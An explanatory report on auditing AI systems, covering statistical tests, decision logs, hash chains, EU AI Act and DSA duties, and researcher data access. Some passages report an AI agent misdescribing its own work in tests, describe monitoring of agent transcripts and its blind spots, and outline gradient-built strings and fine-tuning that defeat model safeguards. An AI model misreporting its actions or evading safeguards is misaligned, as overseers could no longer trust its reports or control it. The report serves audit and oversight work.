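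Yan and Zhang proved a related limit for flexible models. They measured flexibility by the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs for which a family of models can produce every possible combination of decisions. For a maximum error of one point, the limit applies once the VC dimension is well above 10,000. No strategy then does much better than random sampling for at least one population and model, because the decisions an auditor has seen give almost no information about the rest. This is a worst case, and a real neural network may have regularities that an auditor could exploit. But the auditor can't count on them, so it is safer to base a budget on the random-sampling figures.

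The query counts above assume that the company answers truthfully. Yan and Zhang's method of tracking every matching model gives an estimate that stays accurate even if, after the audit, the company switches to another model in the family that gives the same answers. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) proved that if the family can fit any data, no strategy limits the effect of such a switch better than random sampling. In *Fairness Auditing*, Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026) calculated how much unfairness the switch could add.

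### Why checking every day causes false alarms

A result is statistically significant at the 5% level if a compliant system would produce one at least as extreme no more than 5% of the time. That guarantee holds if the auditor fixes the sample size in advance and checks the results once. It doesn't cover an auditor who checks a continuously running automated audit every day and stops as soon as the results are significant.

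If an auditor checks the results every day and stops only when the system appears noncompliant, each check is another chance to wrongly flag a compliant system. If each day adds the same amount of data, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 14% after five days, 19% after ten and 25% after twenty. As Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, an auditor who never stops checking will eventually flag every compliant system.

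### Betting against compliance

Anytime-valid tests let an auditor check the results after every observation and stop at any point. The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and repeatedly bets against the claim that the system complies. The odds are set so that, if the claim is true, the stake doesn't grow on average. The chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%. If that chance were higher, an auditor who stopped at 20 would finish with more than 1 on average, which the odds don't allow. To keep the false-alarm rate at or below α, the auditor rejects the claim when the stake reaches 1/α.

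Suppose a company says its chatbot answers at least 90% of questions correctly, and the auditor suspects the true figure is 70%. After each answer, the auditor multiplies the stake by the probability of that result at 70% accuracy, divided by its probability at 90% accuracy. A correct answer multiplies the stake by 0.7 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.78. A wrong answer multiplies it by 0.3 ÷ 0.1, or 3. If the chatbot's accuracy is 90%, the average multiplier is 0.9 × (0.7 ÷ 0.9) + 0.1 × 3 = 1, so the bet is fair.

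| Answers so far | Wrong answers so far | Stake |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 3 | 4.6 |
| 15 | 4 | 5.1 |
| 20 | 6 | 21.6 |

If the twentieth answer is wrong, the stake passes 20 and the auditor can report a failure. If the chatbot had made only two mistakes, as expected at 90% accuracy, the stake would have fallen to about 0.1.

An auditor who can stop at any time needs stronger evidence to report a failure. One who had committed in advance to exactly 20 questions could have reported a failure after five mistakes, but here five mistakes would bring the stake to only 5.6, which is too low. The auditor can also miss a real shortfall by choosing the wrong bet. If the chatbot's true accuracy were 85%, below the company's claim, a bet on 70% would tend to lose money. Zhou and colleagues therefore also tested bets that adjust to the failure rate seen so far.

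### How many queries this saves

Zhou and colleagues combined these bets with a search for weak spots. They tested the claim that the system meets a minimum accuracy in every subgroup that makes up at least 5% of the inputs. After each labelled answer, their software updated its prediction of where the system was weakest and usually drew the next question from there. Choosing questions this way can help even with a flexible model, because the aim is to find one failure rather than estimate an average.

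The first experiment used 448 difficult science questions to simulate a model that did badly in chemistry. The required accuracy was 85%, and auditors could use at most 250 labelled answers. An auditor who already knew where the weakness was could prove it with 15 to 25 answers, at most 10% of the limit. Software that had to find the weakness needed more answers, but did substantially better than auditors who fixed their sampling plan in advance. The most successful version adjusted its bets and also spread its stake over different starting points, so that losses during the early search mattered less.

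The second experiment audited a language model that extracts information about patients' circumstances, such as housing and drug use, from hospital notes. People had already checked 2,268 of its answers, covering 28 categories in 81 notes. They agreed with 88% of the answers overall, but agreement by category ranged from 58% to 100%, and 11 categories fell below the required 83%. The auditing software could use at most 400 of these answers. It learned to concentrate on the weak categories, and the method that used adjustable bets with spread-out starting points again needed the fewest answers of the adaptive methods.

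Passing a system takes longer than failing it. Zhou and colleagues proved that no anytime-valid test can usefully conclude that a search has failed until the search has used up a preset budget, which was 40 answers in these experiments. After that, a second series of bets can build up evidence that the subgroups the auditor is choosing meet the standard. Such evidence shows only that one search found nothing. In the science experiment, auditors with fixed sampling plans frequently passed models with a planted weakness.

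### Many comparisons at once

An audit that tests many subgroups will produce some significant results by chance. Morosini and colleagues estimated how three changes to a profile affected six measures of the feed for each of 14 personas, which makes 252 effects. At the 5% level, chance alone would make about 13 of them significant. They found 26 significant effects, so perhaps half are real, but we can't tell which ones from the count alone.

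The 18 averages across all personas illustrate how to correct for this. If none of the changes had an effect, 18 independent tests would still have a 60% chance of producing at least one significant result. Two of the averages were significant. An older birth date increased the extra toxic content in the For You feed by 0.8 percentage points (p = 0.031), and a more urban location reduced the extra polarising content by 1.6 points (p = 0.024).

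Morosini and colleagues then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. It ranks the results by p-value and sets stricter thresholds for the smaller ones. With 18 tests, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05 × 1/18, or 0.0028, and the second smallest below 0.05 × 2/18, or 0.0056. A result that misses its own threshold still counts as significant if one with a larger p-value meets its threshold. No result met its threshold, so neither finding remained significant.

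There was still evidence that X responded to the profiles. For each of the six measures, the researchers also tested the hypothesis that all 42 persona-level effects were zero, and they rejected it every time, even after correction. The effects differed in direction, so they partly cancelled in the average. For left-leaning posts, none of the three average effects was significant, but seven of the persona-level effects were.

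A change that adds four points of toxic content for half the users and removes four for the other half has an average effect of zero. To detect this pattern, an auditor can split the sample in half and compare the effects in the two halves. The margin of error on the difference is twice the margin on the overall effect, so getting back to the original precision takes four times as many queries.

An auditor can run fewer tests by treating the first audit as a search and retesting only its findings on new accounts. This second round needs 26 comparisons instead of 252. If 13 of the 26 persona-level effects were flukes, fewer than one of those 13 would be expected to reach significance again.

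### Correcting machine labels

Collecting more posts reduces random error but doesn't remove a classifier's bias. A model that wrongly flags 2% of harmless posts will do so however many it labels. People can correct the total by labelling a small random sample of the same posts and measuring how far off the machine was:

corrected share = machine's share in all posts + (people's share − machine's share in the hand-labelled sample)

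The classifier in the earlier example finds 90% of toxic posts and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. Among 100,000 posts, of which 4% are toxic, it flags 5.5%. If people label a random sample of 2,000 of these posts, they should find about 80 toxic ones, while the classifier will have flagged about 110 of the same 2,000. The flagged share is therefore about 1.5 percentage points too high as an estimate of the toxic share, and subtracting this from 5.5% gives 4%.

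The corrected figure has a margin of about ±0.7 points, compared with ±0.9 for the 2,000 hand labels alone. Reaching ±0.7 with hand labels alone would take about 3,200 of them. The saving grows quickly as the classifier gets more accurate. If it made a quarter as many mistakes, these 2,000 hand labels would give the same margin as about 11,000 without the classifier. Statisticians call the general method prediction-powered inference.

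The hand-labelled posts have to be a random sample, because a set of clear-cut cases would make the machine look too accurate. For the two feeds in the earlier example, 2,000 hand labels from each would recover the true two-point difference, with a margin of error of about one point.

The 200 posts that Morosini and colleagues labelled by hand are enough to identify a poor classifier, but too few to correct a comparison when the difference is small. In the toxic-post example, 200 labels would leave a margin of error of about ±2.1 points on each feed's share of toxic posts, which is wider than the difference between the feeds.

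## What can logs show that tests cannot?

Most of the methods so far are tests, which show what a system does with inputs an auditor has chosen. A log is a record a system makes automatically as it works, so it shows what happened to real people. If a lender logs every application, an auditor can learn how often the software approves each group without sending in hundreds of invented applications.

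Testing a model on its own can also miss faults in how an organisation uses it. A lender's model might score applicants correctly while another program compares the scores with last year's cutoff. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites a finding that more than 57% of measures for responsible AI target the model and only 3% target the full system. A log of final decisions covers the whole system, including any staff who can overrule the software.

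However, a log covers only what has happened. If nobody over 80 has applied for a loan, the log contains no evidence of how the software treats people over 80. People who gave up before applying don't appear in it either.

### What a useful record contains

A log can be anything from a list of error messages to a full copy of every decision. Auditability depends on what the log records, and *Can AI be Auditable?* lists poor logging among the main organisational obstacles to audits. For decisions about people, an auditor needs at least six fields, plus a case number to link them.

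| Field | What an auditor can find out with it |
|---|---|
| Time | When a change began and how long it lasted |
| Model version and settings | Whether the change coincided with a new release |
| Input, or its fingerprint | Whether another version would have decided differently (full input only), or whether a document produced later matches the one the system received |
| Output | What the software recommended, and by how much the case passed or failed |
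| Human override | Whether a person changed the result, who it was and why |
| Outcome | Whether the decision turned out well, for example whether the borrower repaid |

The fingerprint is a hash, a short code that software computes from the data. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing one digit changes the hash. A lender can log the hash in place of a sensitive form. If the applicant later produces the form, an auditor can check whether it is the one the software received. But nobody can rerun the decision from the hash alone.

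Without the override field, an auditor may blame the wrong part of the system. Suppose the software recommends approval for 55% of each group, and loan officers then approve a further 6% of one group and 1% of the other. The software did not cause the resulting gap of five percentage points in final approvals. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies often treat an organisation chart as proof of human oversight. Better evidence includes the reviewer's name, what triggers a review and what happened afterwards.

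The outcome of a decision may not be known for years, if ever. A lender learns whether the people it approved repaid their loans, but not whether the people it refused would have.

### Dating a change

Suppose a lender receives 2,000 applications a week from each of two groups. Halfway through week 4, it replaces version 3.1 of its model with version 3.2.

| Week | Model version | Group A approved | Group B approved | Gap in points |
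|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 60.2% | 55.9% | 4.3 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 59.4% | 55.3% | 4.1 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 60.5% | 56.1% | 4.4 |
| 4 | 3.1, then 3.2 | 60.3% | 52.3% | 8.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 60.8% | 48.7% | 12.1 |
| 6 | 3.2 | 59.9% | 48.1% | 11.8 |

The log covers every applicant, so each gap exactly describes that week's decisions. Gaps still vary by chance because different people apply each week. By the formula in the previous section, two weeks' gaps would usually differ by no more than about 4.3 points if nothing had changed. The gap rose by 7.7 points between weeks 3 and 5, well outside that range.

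Each record has a time and a version, so the auditor can also split week 4 at the switch between versions. The gap was 4.2 points before the switch and 11.8 after it. Group A's approval rate barely moved, and the gap grew because the lender approved about 150 fewer people in group B each week. If the lender noticed after six weeks, it would have made about 900 fewer approvals than under the old version. It could use the log to find the refused applicants and reconsider their applications. A yearly audit with test applications might have found the gap, but not when it began or whom it affected.

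The log doesn't show why the gap grew. Version 3.2 might give more weight to short job histories, or handle missing payslips differently. The cause might instead be an advertising campaign that started the same day and attracted people in group B with larger debts. The auditor can check for this by comparing the incomes and debts in the logged applications before and after the switch.

Rerunning old cases is a stronger check. The auditor feeds week 3's applications to version 3.2 and week 5's to version 3.1. If version 3.2 also produces a gap of about 12 points for week 3's applicants, a change in who applied can't be the cause. The auditor needs the full inputs and a working copy of the old model. The rerun would not show whether version 3.2 predicts repayment better, which the lender might offer as a justification.

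A lender can make the question easier to answer by randomly assigning applicants to the old or new version for the first few weeks, so that the log records the results of an experiment. A lender that checks its gap every week also needs the anytime-valid tests described earlier.

### Making later edits visible

A company that keeps its own log may want to change it after a complaint. Hash chains make such changes detectable:

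1. The software writes the first record and computes its hash.
2. It adds that hash to the second record and computes a hash of the two together.
3. It repeats this for every new record, so each hash depends on all the records before it.
4. Every midnight, the company sends the latest hash to a third party, such as a regulator, which stores it with the date.
5. An auditor later obtains the log, recomputes every hash from the start and compares the results with the stored ones.

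If rₙ is record number n and H is the hash function, the rule is:

hₙ = H(rₙ followed by hₙ₋₁)

Suppose the log has 10,000 records and the lender changes a refusal to an approval in record 500. That changes hash 500, which is used to calculate hash 501, so every later hash changes too. The lender can recompute all 9,501 affected hashes in a moment, and the new chain will be consistent. But the last hash will no longer match the one the third party holds. The chain therefore gives little protection against the company that runs it unless someone else holds a copy of the last hash. If the third party has a hash for each night, the auditor can also tell on which day the first altered record was written. The third party stores only the hashes, so it doesn't need to see any customer's data.

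A match shows that nobody has changed, removed or reordered the records since the company lodged the hash, but not that the records were true. Software that wrote "approved" for people it had refused would still produce a valid chain. The company could also leave out some decisions, or alter the day's records before lodging their hash.

An auditor can look for omissions by comparing the log with records that other people hold, such as bank transfers and applicants' refusal letters. The auditor can also submit test applications and check whether they appear in the log. If the lender left out 5% of records at random, 60 test applications would have a 95% chance of exposing at least one omission. Test applications would be less useful if the lender could recognise them or left out only one kind of case. Proving that the logged model version made the decision requires separate cryptographic methods.

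### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act will make logs compulsory for high-risk systems, including most software that assesses whether a person should get credit. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed most of these duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. In the table, the provider is the company that develops the system and the deployer is the organisation that uses it.

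| Article | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
| 19 | The provider keeps the logs it controls for at least six months | Same dates |
| 26 | The deployer monitors the system, reports risks and serious incidents, and keeps the logs it controls for at least six months | Same dates |
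| 72 | The provider collects and analyses data on the system's performance throughout its life | 2 August 2026, though with doubtful effect until the other duties apply |

*Article 12* of the AI Act, on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, lists the purposes of logging as identifying risks and substantial modifications and supporting monitoring by the provider and the deployer. It specifies fields only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd, where logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The Act gives no specific guidance on which data other systems should record (appliedAI Institute, *Record-keeping*), so a lender might comply without logging whether its customers repaid.

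If a company keeps logs for only the six-month minimum, a yearly auditor could find that half the year's records have gone. Article 19, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, and *Article 26* on the Service Desk also require the retention period to suit the system's purpose, so some companies will have to keep logs for longer. Data protection law can require earlier deletion. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the documents that their sector's rules already require.

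The EU did not postpone the part of the Act that contains *Article 72*. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* treats the duty as having applied to AI in certain regulated products since 2 August 2026. But the postponed part contains the rules that define a high-risk system and the requirements that providers have to monitor, so it is unclear how much providers must do under Article 72 before December 2027. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, with an optional template.

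Many existing systems may escape these duties for longer. Under the transitional rules in EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, a high-risk system already on the market before its application date is covered only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If the lender's model is already in use in 2027, a new version could bring it under these duties if the change counts as significant, and a version log would help to settle whether it does.

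#### Incident reports

A deployer that finds a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it has reason to think normal use of the system creates a risk, it must also suspend that use. Serious incidents include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so discrimination by a lending model could qualify. With a good log, the lender could report when the problem began, which version was running and how many people it affected.

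Providers have a separate duty to report serious incidents to national authorities. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) opened a consultation on how to report them. The Commission had not published the final guidance by July 2026, when the EU adopted its new timetable, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

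#### The logging standards

Two technical standards should fill in some of what Article 12 leaves open. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard, describes what an AI system's logging should be able to do and how to structure recorded events. A draft European standard, prEN 18229-1, refers to it and is meant to support compliance with the Act. According to the German engineering association VDE, the European draft distinguishes changes inside the system, such as in its data or performance, from changes outside it, such as in its users. It also covers how to choose which events to log and what deployers need for their own monitoring.

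Neither standard was final in June 2026. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that the international one had reached its final draft and that the European one was out for comment. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025) gives June 2027 as the expected publication date for the European edition of the international standard. If it is published then, companies will have less than six months to apply it before the first logging duties begin.

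### Platform decisions in a public log

The DSA already requires online platforms to publish records of individual decisions. When a platform removes a post, limits its reach or suspends an account, it must give the user a statement of reasons and file that statement, without personal data, in the DSA Transparency Database, which the Commission opened in September 2023. Earlier transparency reports gave totals for six months or more, as *Automated Transparency* (2024) notes, and revealed little about individual decisions.

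*The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) examined the database's first 100 days. Sixteen of the 17 very large platforms that the Commission first designated filed at least one statement. Eight social media platforms filed 353 million statements, or 23.8% of the total, so the database was growing by about 15 million statements a day. The study also compared the social media statements with the platforms' own transparency reports and found many inconsistencies, with X's data the worst.

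Each statement in the database indicates whether the platform made the decision automatically. *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023) found that automated systems handled most of the reported cases, but X reported using none. Outsiders can't tell from the database alone whether people at X really made every decision or the company filled in the field wrongly.

Many statements are also vague. The DSA requires reasons to be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible", but sets no benchmark. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) explains that the form has 35 fields and that a platform must choose one of 17 broad categories. Three of these are catch-alls, and the fields for a more specific category are optional. Most platforms' statements cite a breach of the terms and conditions and little else.

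*Record Sufficiency* (2026) took one real statement from each of 25 platforms and checked it against ten questions about what a decision record should preserve. A language model graded the statements and the author checked its work. Every published statement identified the platform and whether the decision was automated. But only five answered "no" in the field on whether the content was illegal, so a reader of the other 20 can't use that field to rule out an accusation of illegality. The paper doesn't consider the format's gaps a defect, because the database exists to provide transparency at scale and has to leave out personal data.

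The database is therefore better for counting decisions than for judging them. An auditor can see that a platform's removals for hate speech doubled in a week, but the form has no field for the post itself, the software version or the result of an appeal. The database also covers only restrictions, so if a user reports a threat and the platform leaves it up, the platform files no statement of reasons.

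### Logs of AI agents

An AI agent may open files, run programs and send emails before it gives an answer, so a log of the answer alone omits most of what an auditor needs. For each step, the log should include the agent's instructions, the tool it used, the exact request, the result, whose permissions it had and any human approval. Where possible, the tools should write these records, because the agent may misdescribe its own work, as Claude Fable 5.2 did in peralice's tests. The model's written reasoning is worth keeping too, although it may be incomplete.

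An agent's actions may also be spread across several companies' systems. One company's log might record a request to pay an invoice, and another company's log might record the payment. An auditor can connect them only if both logs include the same identifier. Article 72 requires providers to analyse, where relevant, how a high-risk system interacts with other AI systems, but auditors have little established practice to follow. Of the 58 documents on system-level audits that Davis and colleagues reviewed, about two-thirds proposed an approach instead of applying an existing one. Fewer than a third dealt with general-purpose, generative or multimodal AI.

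A widely used agent produces too many transcripts for people to read, but a monitoring model can read them all and pass the most suspicious to people, much as Petri's judge ranks test conversations. Real transcripts have an advantage over test ones because the agent has fewer signs that it is being tested. Fixed rules can catch some problems more reliably than a model can, such as an agent using a password that nobody gave it for the task.

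The monitoring model will miss some bad sessions, so people should also read a random sample of the ones it passed. This can show that a problem isn't common, but it is a poor way to rule out a rare and serious one. If people read 3,000 passed sessions and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 of all passed sessions are bad. If the agent handles a million sessions a week, the monitoring model could still be passing almost 1,000 bad ones.

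### Privacy, volume and missing data

Privacy is the most obvious objection to detailed logs. A lender's log contains people's incomes and debts, and a chatbot's may contain medical questions. The longer a company keeps its logs, the more a leak would expose. To reduce the risk, a company can replace names with codes and store the key separately, or let auditors run calculations on its computers and take away only the totals.

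Deleting a record breaks a hash chain, so a common solution is to keep the personal data elsewhere and put only its hash in the chain. The company can then delete the data without breaking the chain. It should add a secret random number to each person's data before hashing, and delete that number too. Otherwise, someone could hash every plausible combination of income and postcode until one matched. Once an input is deleted, nobody can rerun the decision that used it.

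Volume is easier to deal with, at least for measuring averages. Suppose a platform makes a million decisions a day, split evenly between two groups, and keeps a random 1% of the records. The 5,000 records from each group are enough to measure an approval gap of the kind above to within about two points each day. But if a user complains about a particular decision, there is a 99% chance that the platform no longer has the record. For loans, jobs and other decisions with large effects on individuals, it makes more sense to keep every record.

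A complete log may still lack the information needed to compare groups. Many companies don't record their customers' ethnicity, and an auditor who guesses it from names and postcodes will usually underestimate the gap between groups. If the guesses are right for 80% of people in each of two equally large groups, and the mistakes are unrelated to the decisions, a true gap of 10 points will appear as 6.

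Since July 2026, a new Article 4a of the AI Act has allowed more companies to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias. They may do this only if it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias or when its retention period ends, whichever comes first. The article doesn't require any more companies to check for bias. It also bars other parties from accessing the data, which may force an outside auditor to rely on the company's own calculation of any bias.

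The company usually controls the rest of the log as well. The 2026 regulation gives the EU's AI Office some powers to preserve and obtain records from the systems it supervises, which include AI built into the largest online platforms. The Office can order a company to retain data, and it can inspect the company's premises, copy its records and seal them during an inspection. These powers don't help if the company has already deleted the records or never made them, and they aren't available to researchers or journalists.

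## What access do outside auditors get, and what does it let them find?

The EU's AI Office can seal a company's premises to protect records during an inspection, but a university researcher investigating the same problem there usually starts with an ordinary user account. How much more the researcher can learn depends on what the company has published, agrees to share or must share by law.

### Four levels of access

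Casper and colleagues describe a grey-box level between black-box and white-box access, where the auditor sees some of a model's internal information, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word. The table shows what an auditor could determine at each level about a chatbot that is supposed to refuse dangerous requests.

| Access | A question it can settle | A question it cannot settle |
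|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Does the chatbot explain how to make a poison when asked in these 200 ways? | Would some other wording get the answer? |
| Grey-box | How close did the chatbot come to answering? | Would a little retraining remove the refusals? |
| White-box | Would a little retraining remove the refusals? | Did the developer know about the weakness before release? |
| Outside-the-box | Did the developer know about the weakness before release? | How does the finished model respond to a request that nobody at the company tried? |

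Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access isn't enough for a rigorous audit. A limited number of queries can reveal a failure but can't rule one out. The auditor also can't test the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses all 200 test requests, the model may have learned to refuse, or a separate filter may have blocked its answers. The difference matters if the company also sells the model without the filter. Asking the chatbot why it refused doesn't help much, because models' explanations often don't match the reasoning behind their answers.

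With white-box access, the auditor can calculate how a small change to each part of the input would push the model towards a failure, and use those calculations to guide the search instead of guessing. This can produce strings of apparent gibberish that defeat a model's safeguards and that a person would be very unlikely to think of. Researchers found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using full access to openly available models to generate such strings, then trying them on the closed models.

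The auditor can also retrain the model on new examples. Developers train models not to give harmful answers, but a small number of harmful examples can undo that training almost completely. An auditor who tries this learns what someone who stole the model could do with it.

White-box access can provide some evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot flatters users by agreeing with their politics. The auditor can train a simple classifier to predict, from the model's internal activity, whether a user sounded liberal or conservative. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't adapting its answers to the user's politics, though a better classifier might succeed. Even if a classifier succeeds, the model may not use that information in its answers.

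Outside-the-box access, which covers material such as training data and internal test results, lets auditors identify what caused a problem and who is responsible. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found child-abuse material that others had overlooked, which they could hardly have done by querying a finished model. Auditors can also learn from a developer's own test results which faults the company already knew about and which tests it never ran.

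### The case against deeper access

Cen and Alur treat black-box access as the necessary minimum and ask when an auditor needs more. They start there because black-box tests work on any kind of model, carry less risk than deeper access and record what the system really does. Google went further in 2021, when it lobbied the EU over the draft AI Act. It said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

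The AuditBench experiments give the sceptics some support, because an AI investigator got less help from white-box tools than from another model that wrote varied prompts. Casper and colleagues list what auditors could do with a model's internals, but auditors may not yet be able to do it well. Casper and colleagues' argument seems stronger for retraining and for company documents than for tools that try to read a model's internal activity.

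The most serious drawback of outside access is the security risk. If an auditor leaked a model's parameters, competitors could copy it and anyone could strip out its safeguards. Casper and colleagues suggest keeping the parameters on the developer's servers while auditors run their tools through an interface. What the interface returns still has to be controlled, because some numbers calculated from the parameters could let an outsider reconstruct the model, though a small subset of the parameters themselves may be safe to share. The developer therefore needs a way to object to particular requests, and someone else has to rule on the objections.

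Auditors could instead work at the developer's offices, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear facilities. The agency employs more than 300 of them, from about 80 countries. Financial auditors sign confidentiality agreements and follow rules on conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues add that a developer's employees may be a bigger threat to its secrets than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers. But even if one employee is a bigger risk than one auditor, letting auditors in still adds to the total risk.

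Securing the parameters does not protect privacy, because training data and logs contain information about people who never agreed to an audit.

The mathematician Maurice Chiodo argues that more access may also be useless without staff to explain what auditors find. Casper and colleagues count technical help from developers as a form of access. An auditor may need a week to work out what an unlabelled database column means, when the person who created it could explain it in one conversation.

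### A legal right to platform data

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers who study large platforms two ways to request data, so they don't have to rely entirely on platforms choosing to share it.

| | Article 40(12) | Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Anything publicly accessible on the platform | Data the platform holds but doesn't publish |
| In effect since | 2023 | October 2025 |
| Who can apply | Researchers independent of commercial interests, with or without an institution | Researchers at a research organisation who meet further conditions |
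| Who decides | The platform | The regulator in the EU country where the platform is established |
| Example | All public posts about an election | Moderators' internal guidelines |

Both routes are only for research on systemic risks in the EU, but the researchers can live elsewhere. In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT, Roblox and Reddit to the services covered (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). It classed ChatGPT as a search engine.

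Non-public data could answer questions that test accounts can't. Platforms constantly try out new features on some users and compare those users with the rest. An audit using test accounts might suggest that a feature harms teenagers, but the platform's own experiment may already have measured the effect on millions of them.

To get such data, a researcher has to become a "vetted researcher". Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, from the Irish media regulator, lists seven conditions:

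- affiliation with a research organisation
- independence from commercial interests
- disclosure of funding
- adequate security and data protection
- a request limited to the data and period the research needs
- a purpose connected with systemic risks or the measures against them
- a commitment to publish the results free of charge

Applicants may go through the regulator in their own country, but its assessment is only advisory. Ireland's regulator makes most of the decisions because many technology companies have their European base there. It was responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services in September 2025, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025).

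#### A failed application

Catalina Goanta, Anda Iamnitchi and a colleague applied for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. They wanted to study how paid influencers and live-streaming had spread political content on the platform during Romania's 2024 presidential election. Their request included public posts that TikTok's research interface didn't reliably provide, along with unpublished material such as reported content and internal moderation guidelines.

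The Irish regulator rejected the application on 19 February 2026. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) explain in *If at first you don't succeed* that it failed five of the seven conditions. They could not prove that they were university researchers, because their documents were not in one of the regulator's official languages. They had applied through the Dutch regulator and expected Dutch law to govern the process, but Irish law did. They had also prepared the application like a request for research funding, but the regulator needed one that could survive a challenge in court.

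Goanta and Iamnitchi blame themselves for much of this, including applying before the regulators had published their guidance. But two of the three applicants had taken part in a pilot of the procedure, so a less experienced team would probably have done no better. Goanta and Iamnitchi now advise applicants to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. A small university may not have these staff available, and journalists and most campaign groups can't apply at all.

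#### What regulators have granted

Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most concerned social media. In September, more than ten months after the route opened, Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS told a conference that regulators had not yet approved any (Bruns, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, 2026).

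After approval, the regulator would send the platform a formal request, and the platform could ask for changes if it didn't have the data or if disclosure would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a law firm's guide, also describes mediation between the regulator and the platform. The regulator sets the technical and legal terms of access, which could range from a file transfer to a secure computer that the data never leaves.

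Researchers also have to describe the data they want without having seen it. The DSA's rules require platforms to publish catalogues of the data they hold, but Weller called the existing ones superficial. Researchers may therefore ask for so much that the request fails the necessity test, or leave out a field they need. Better catalogues would probably help them more than additional guidance.

### Research interfaces and their faults

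For public data, researchers have mostly relied on application programming interfaces (APIs), which let a program request thousands of posts at once. Twitter, now X, withdrew its free academic API in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts, in 2024. Meta has since agreed to new protections for American teenagers in a legal settlement (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Outsiders will need data to judge whether those protections work. According to Gardener (2026), in *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*, a UK taskforce's report on data access, with Boutopoulou as lead author, concluded that researchers still face significant barriers.

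An API that is still available may be unreliable. Goanta and Iamnitchi describe TikTok's as incomplete and prone to errors. Missing posts distort results most when they differ from the rest. If, for example, an API returns 95% of ordinary posts but only 70% of political ones, a researcher will underestimate the share of posts that are political, and collecting more posts through the API won't correct the error.

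Price can exclude researchers too. X offered approved researchers the same level of access that anyone could buy for $5,000 a month, and steered rejected applicants towards the paid version.

#### The decision against X

In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, including €40 million for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The rest concerned X's paid blue checkmark and its public archive of advertisements. A US House committee later published a redacted version of the decision.

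*What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) describes how X handled applications for data access. For five months after the duty to provide access took effect, X had no defined process for assessing applications and approved none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. Three employees handled them part-time, and X sometimes took more than a month to reply to applicants but gave them two weeks to respond. Marsh works for AlgorithmWatch, which had tried unsuccessfully to get data from X, but these details come from the Commission's evidence.

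The decision also settled several disputes about the law. A platform can't reject researchers because they live outside the EU or don't belong to an institution. It can't charge them in a way that restricts their research. It also can't give access only for studies of its software, because the way people use a platform can create systemic risks too. A project may collect posts from other continents if the comparison helps explain a risk in Europe.

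The Commission's most useful ruling for auditors was that X's contractual ban on scraping contradicts Article 40(12). Researchers who meet the conditions can collect public data without asking first. X may still block their software, and they then have to show that they qualify. The ruling supports scraping audits more clearly than sock-puppet audits, because it doesn't explicitly allow researchers to invent users.

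X had until mid-April 2026 to produce a plan for complying. Other platforms may refuse access on different grounds. Marsh and Seiling expect more rejections that cite data protection or independence, which are harder for an outsider to dispute than a rule about where applicants live. Results already vary widely between platforms, with X rejecting about three-quarters of applications for public data and TikTok approving about three-quarters.

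### Reading X's published code

X has published its recommender code, which researchers almost never get from a platform. Bekavac and Mayer traced the timeline back through that code and sorted its components into four classes.

| Class | What the release contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully inspectable | The logic and its values | The ranking system drops posts more than 48 hours old |
| Parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the values X uses | Posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow lose part of their score |
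| Interface only | A request to an outside service | A model called Navi predicts how the viewer will react |
| Opaque | Little more than a name | An internal table lists "evergreen" posts |

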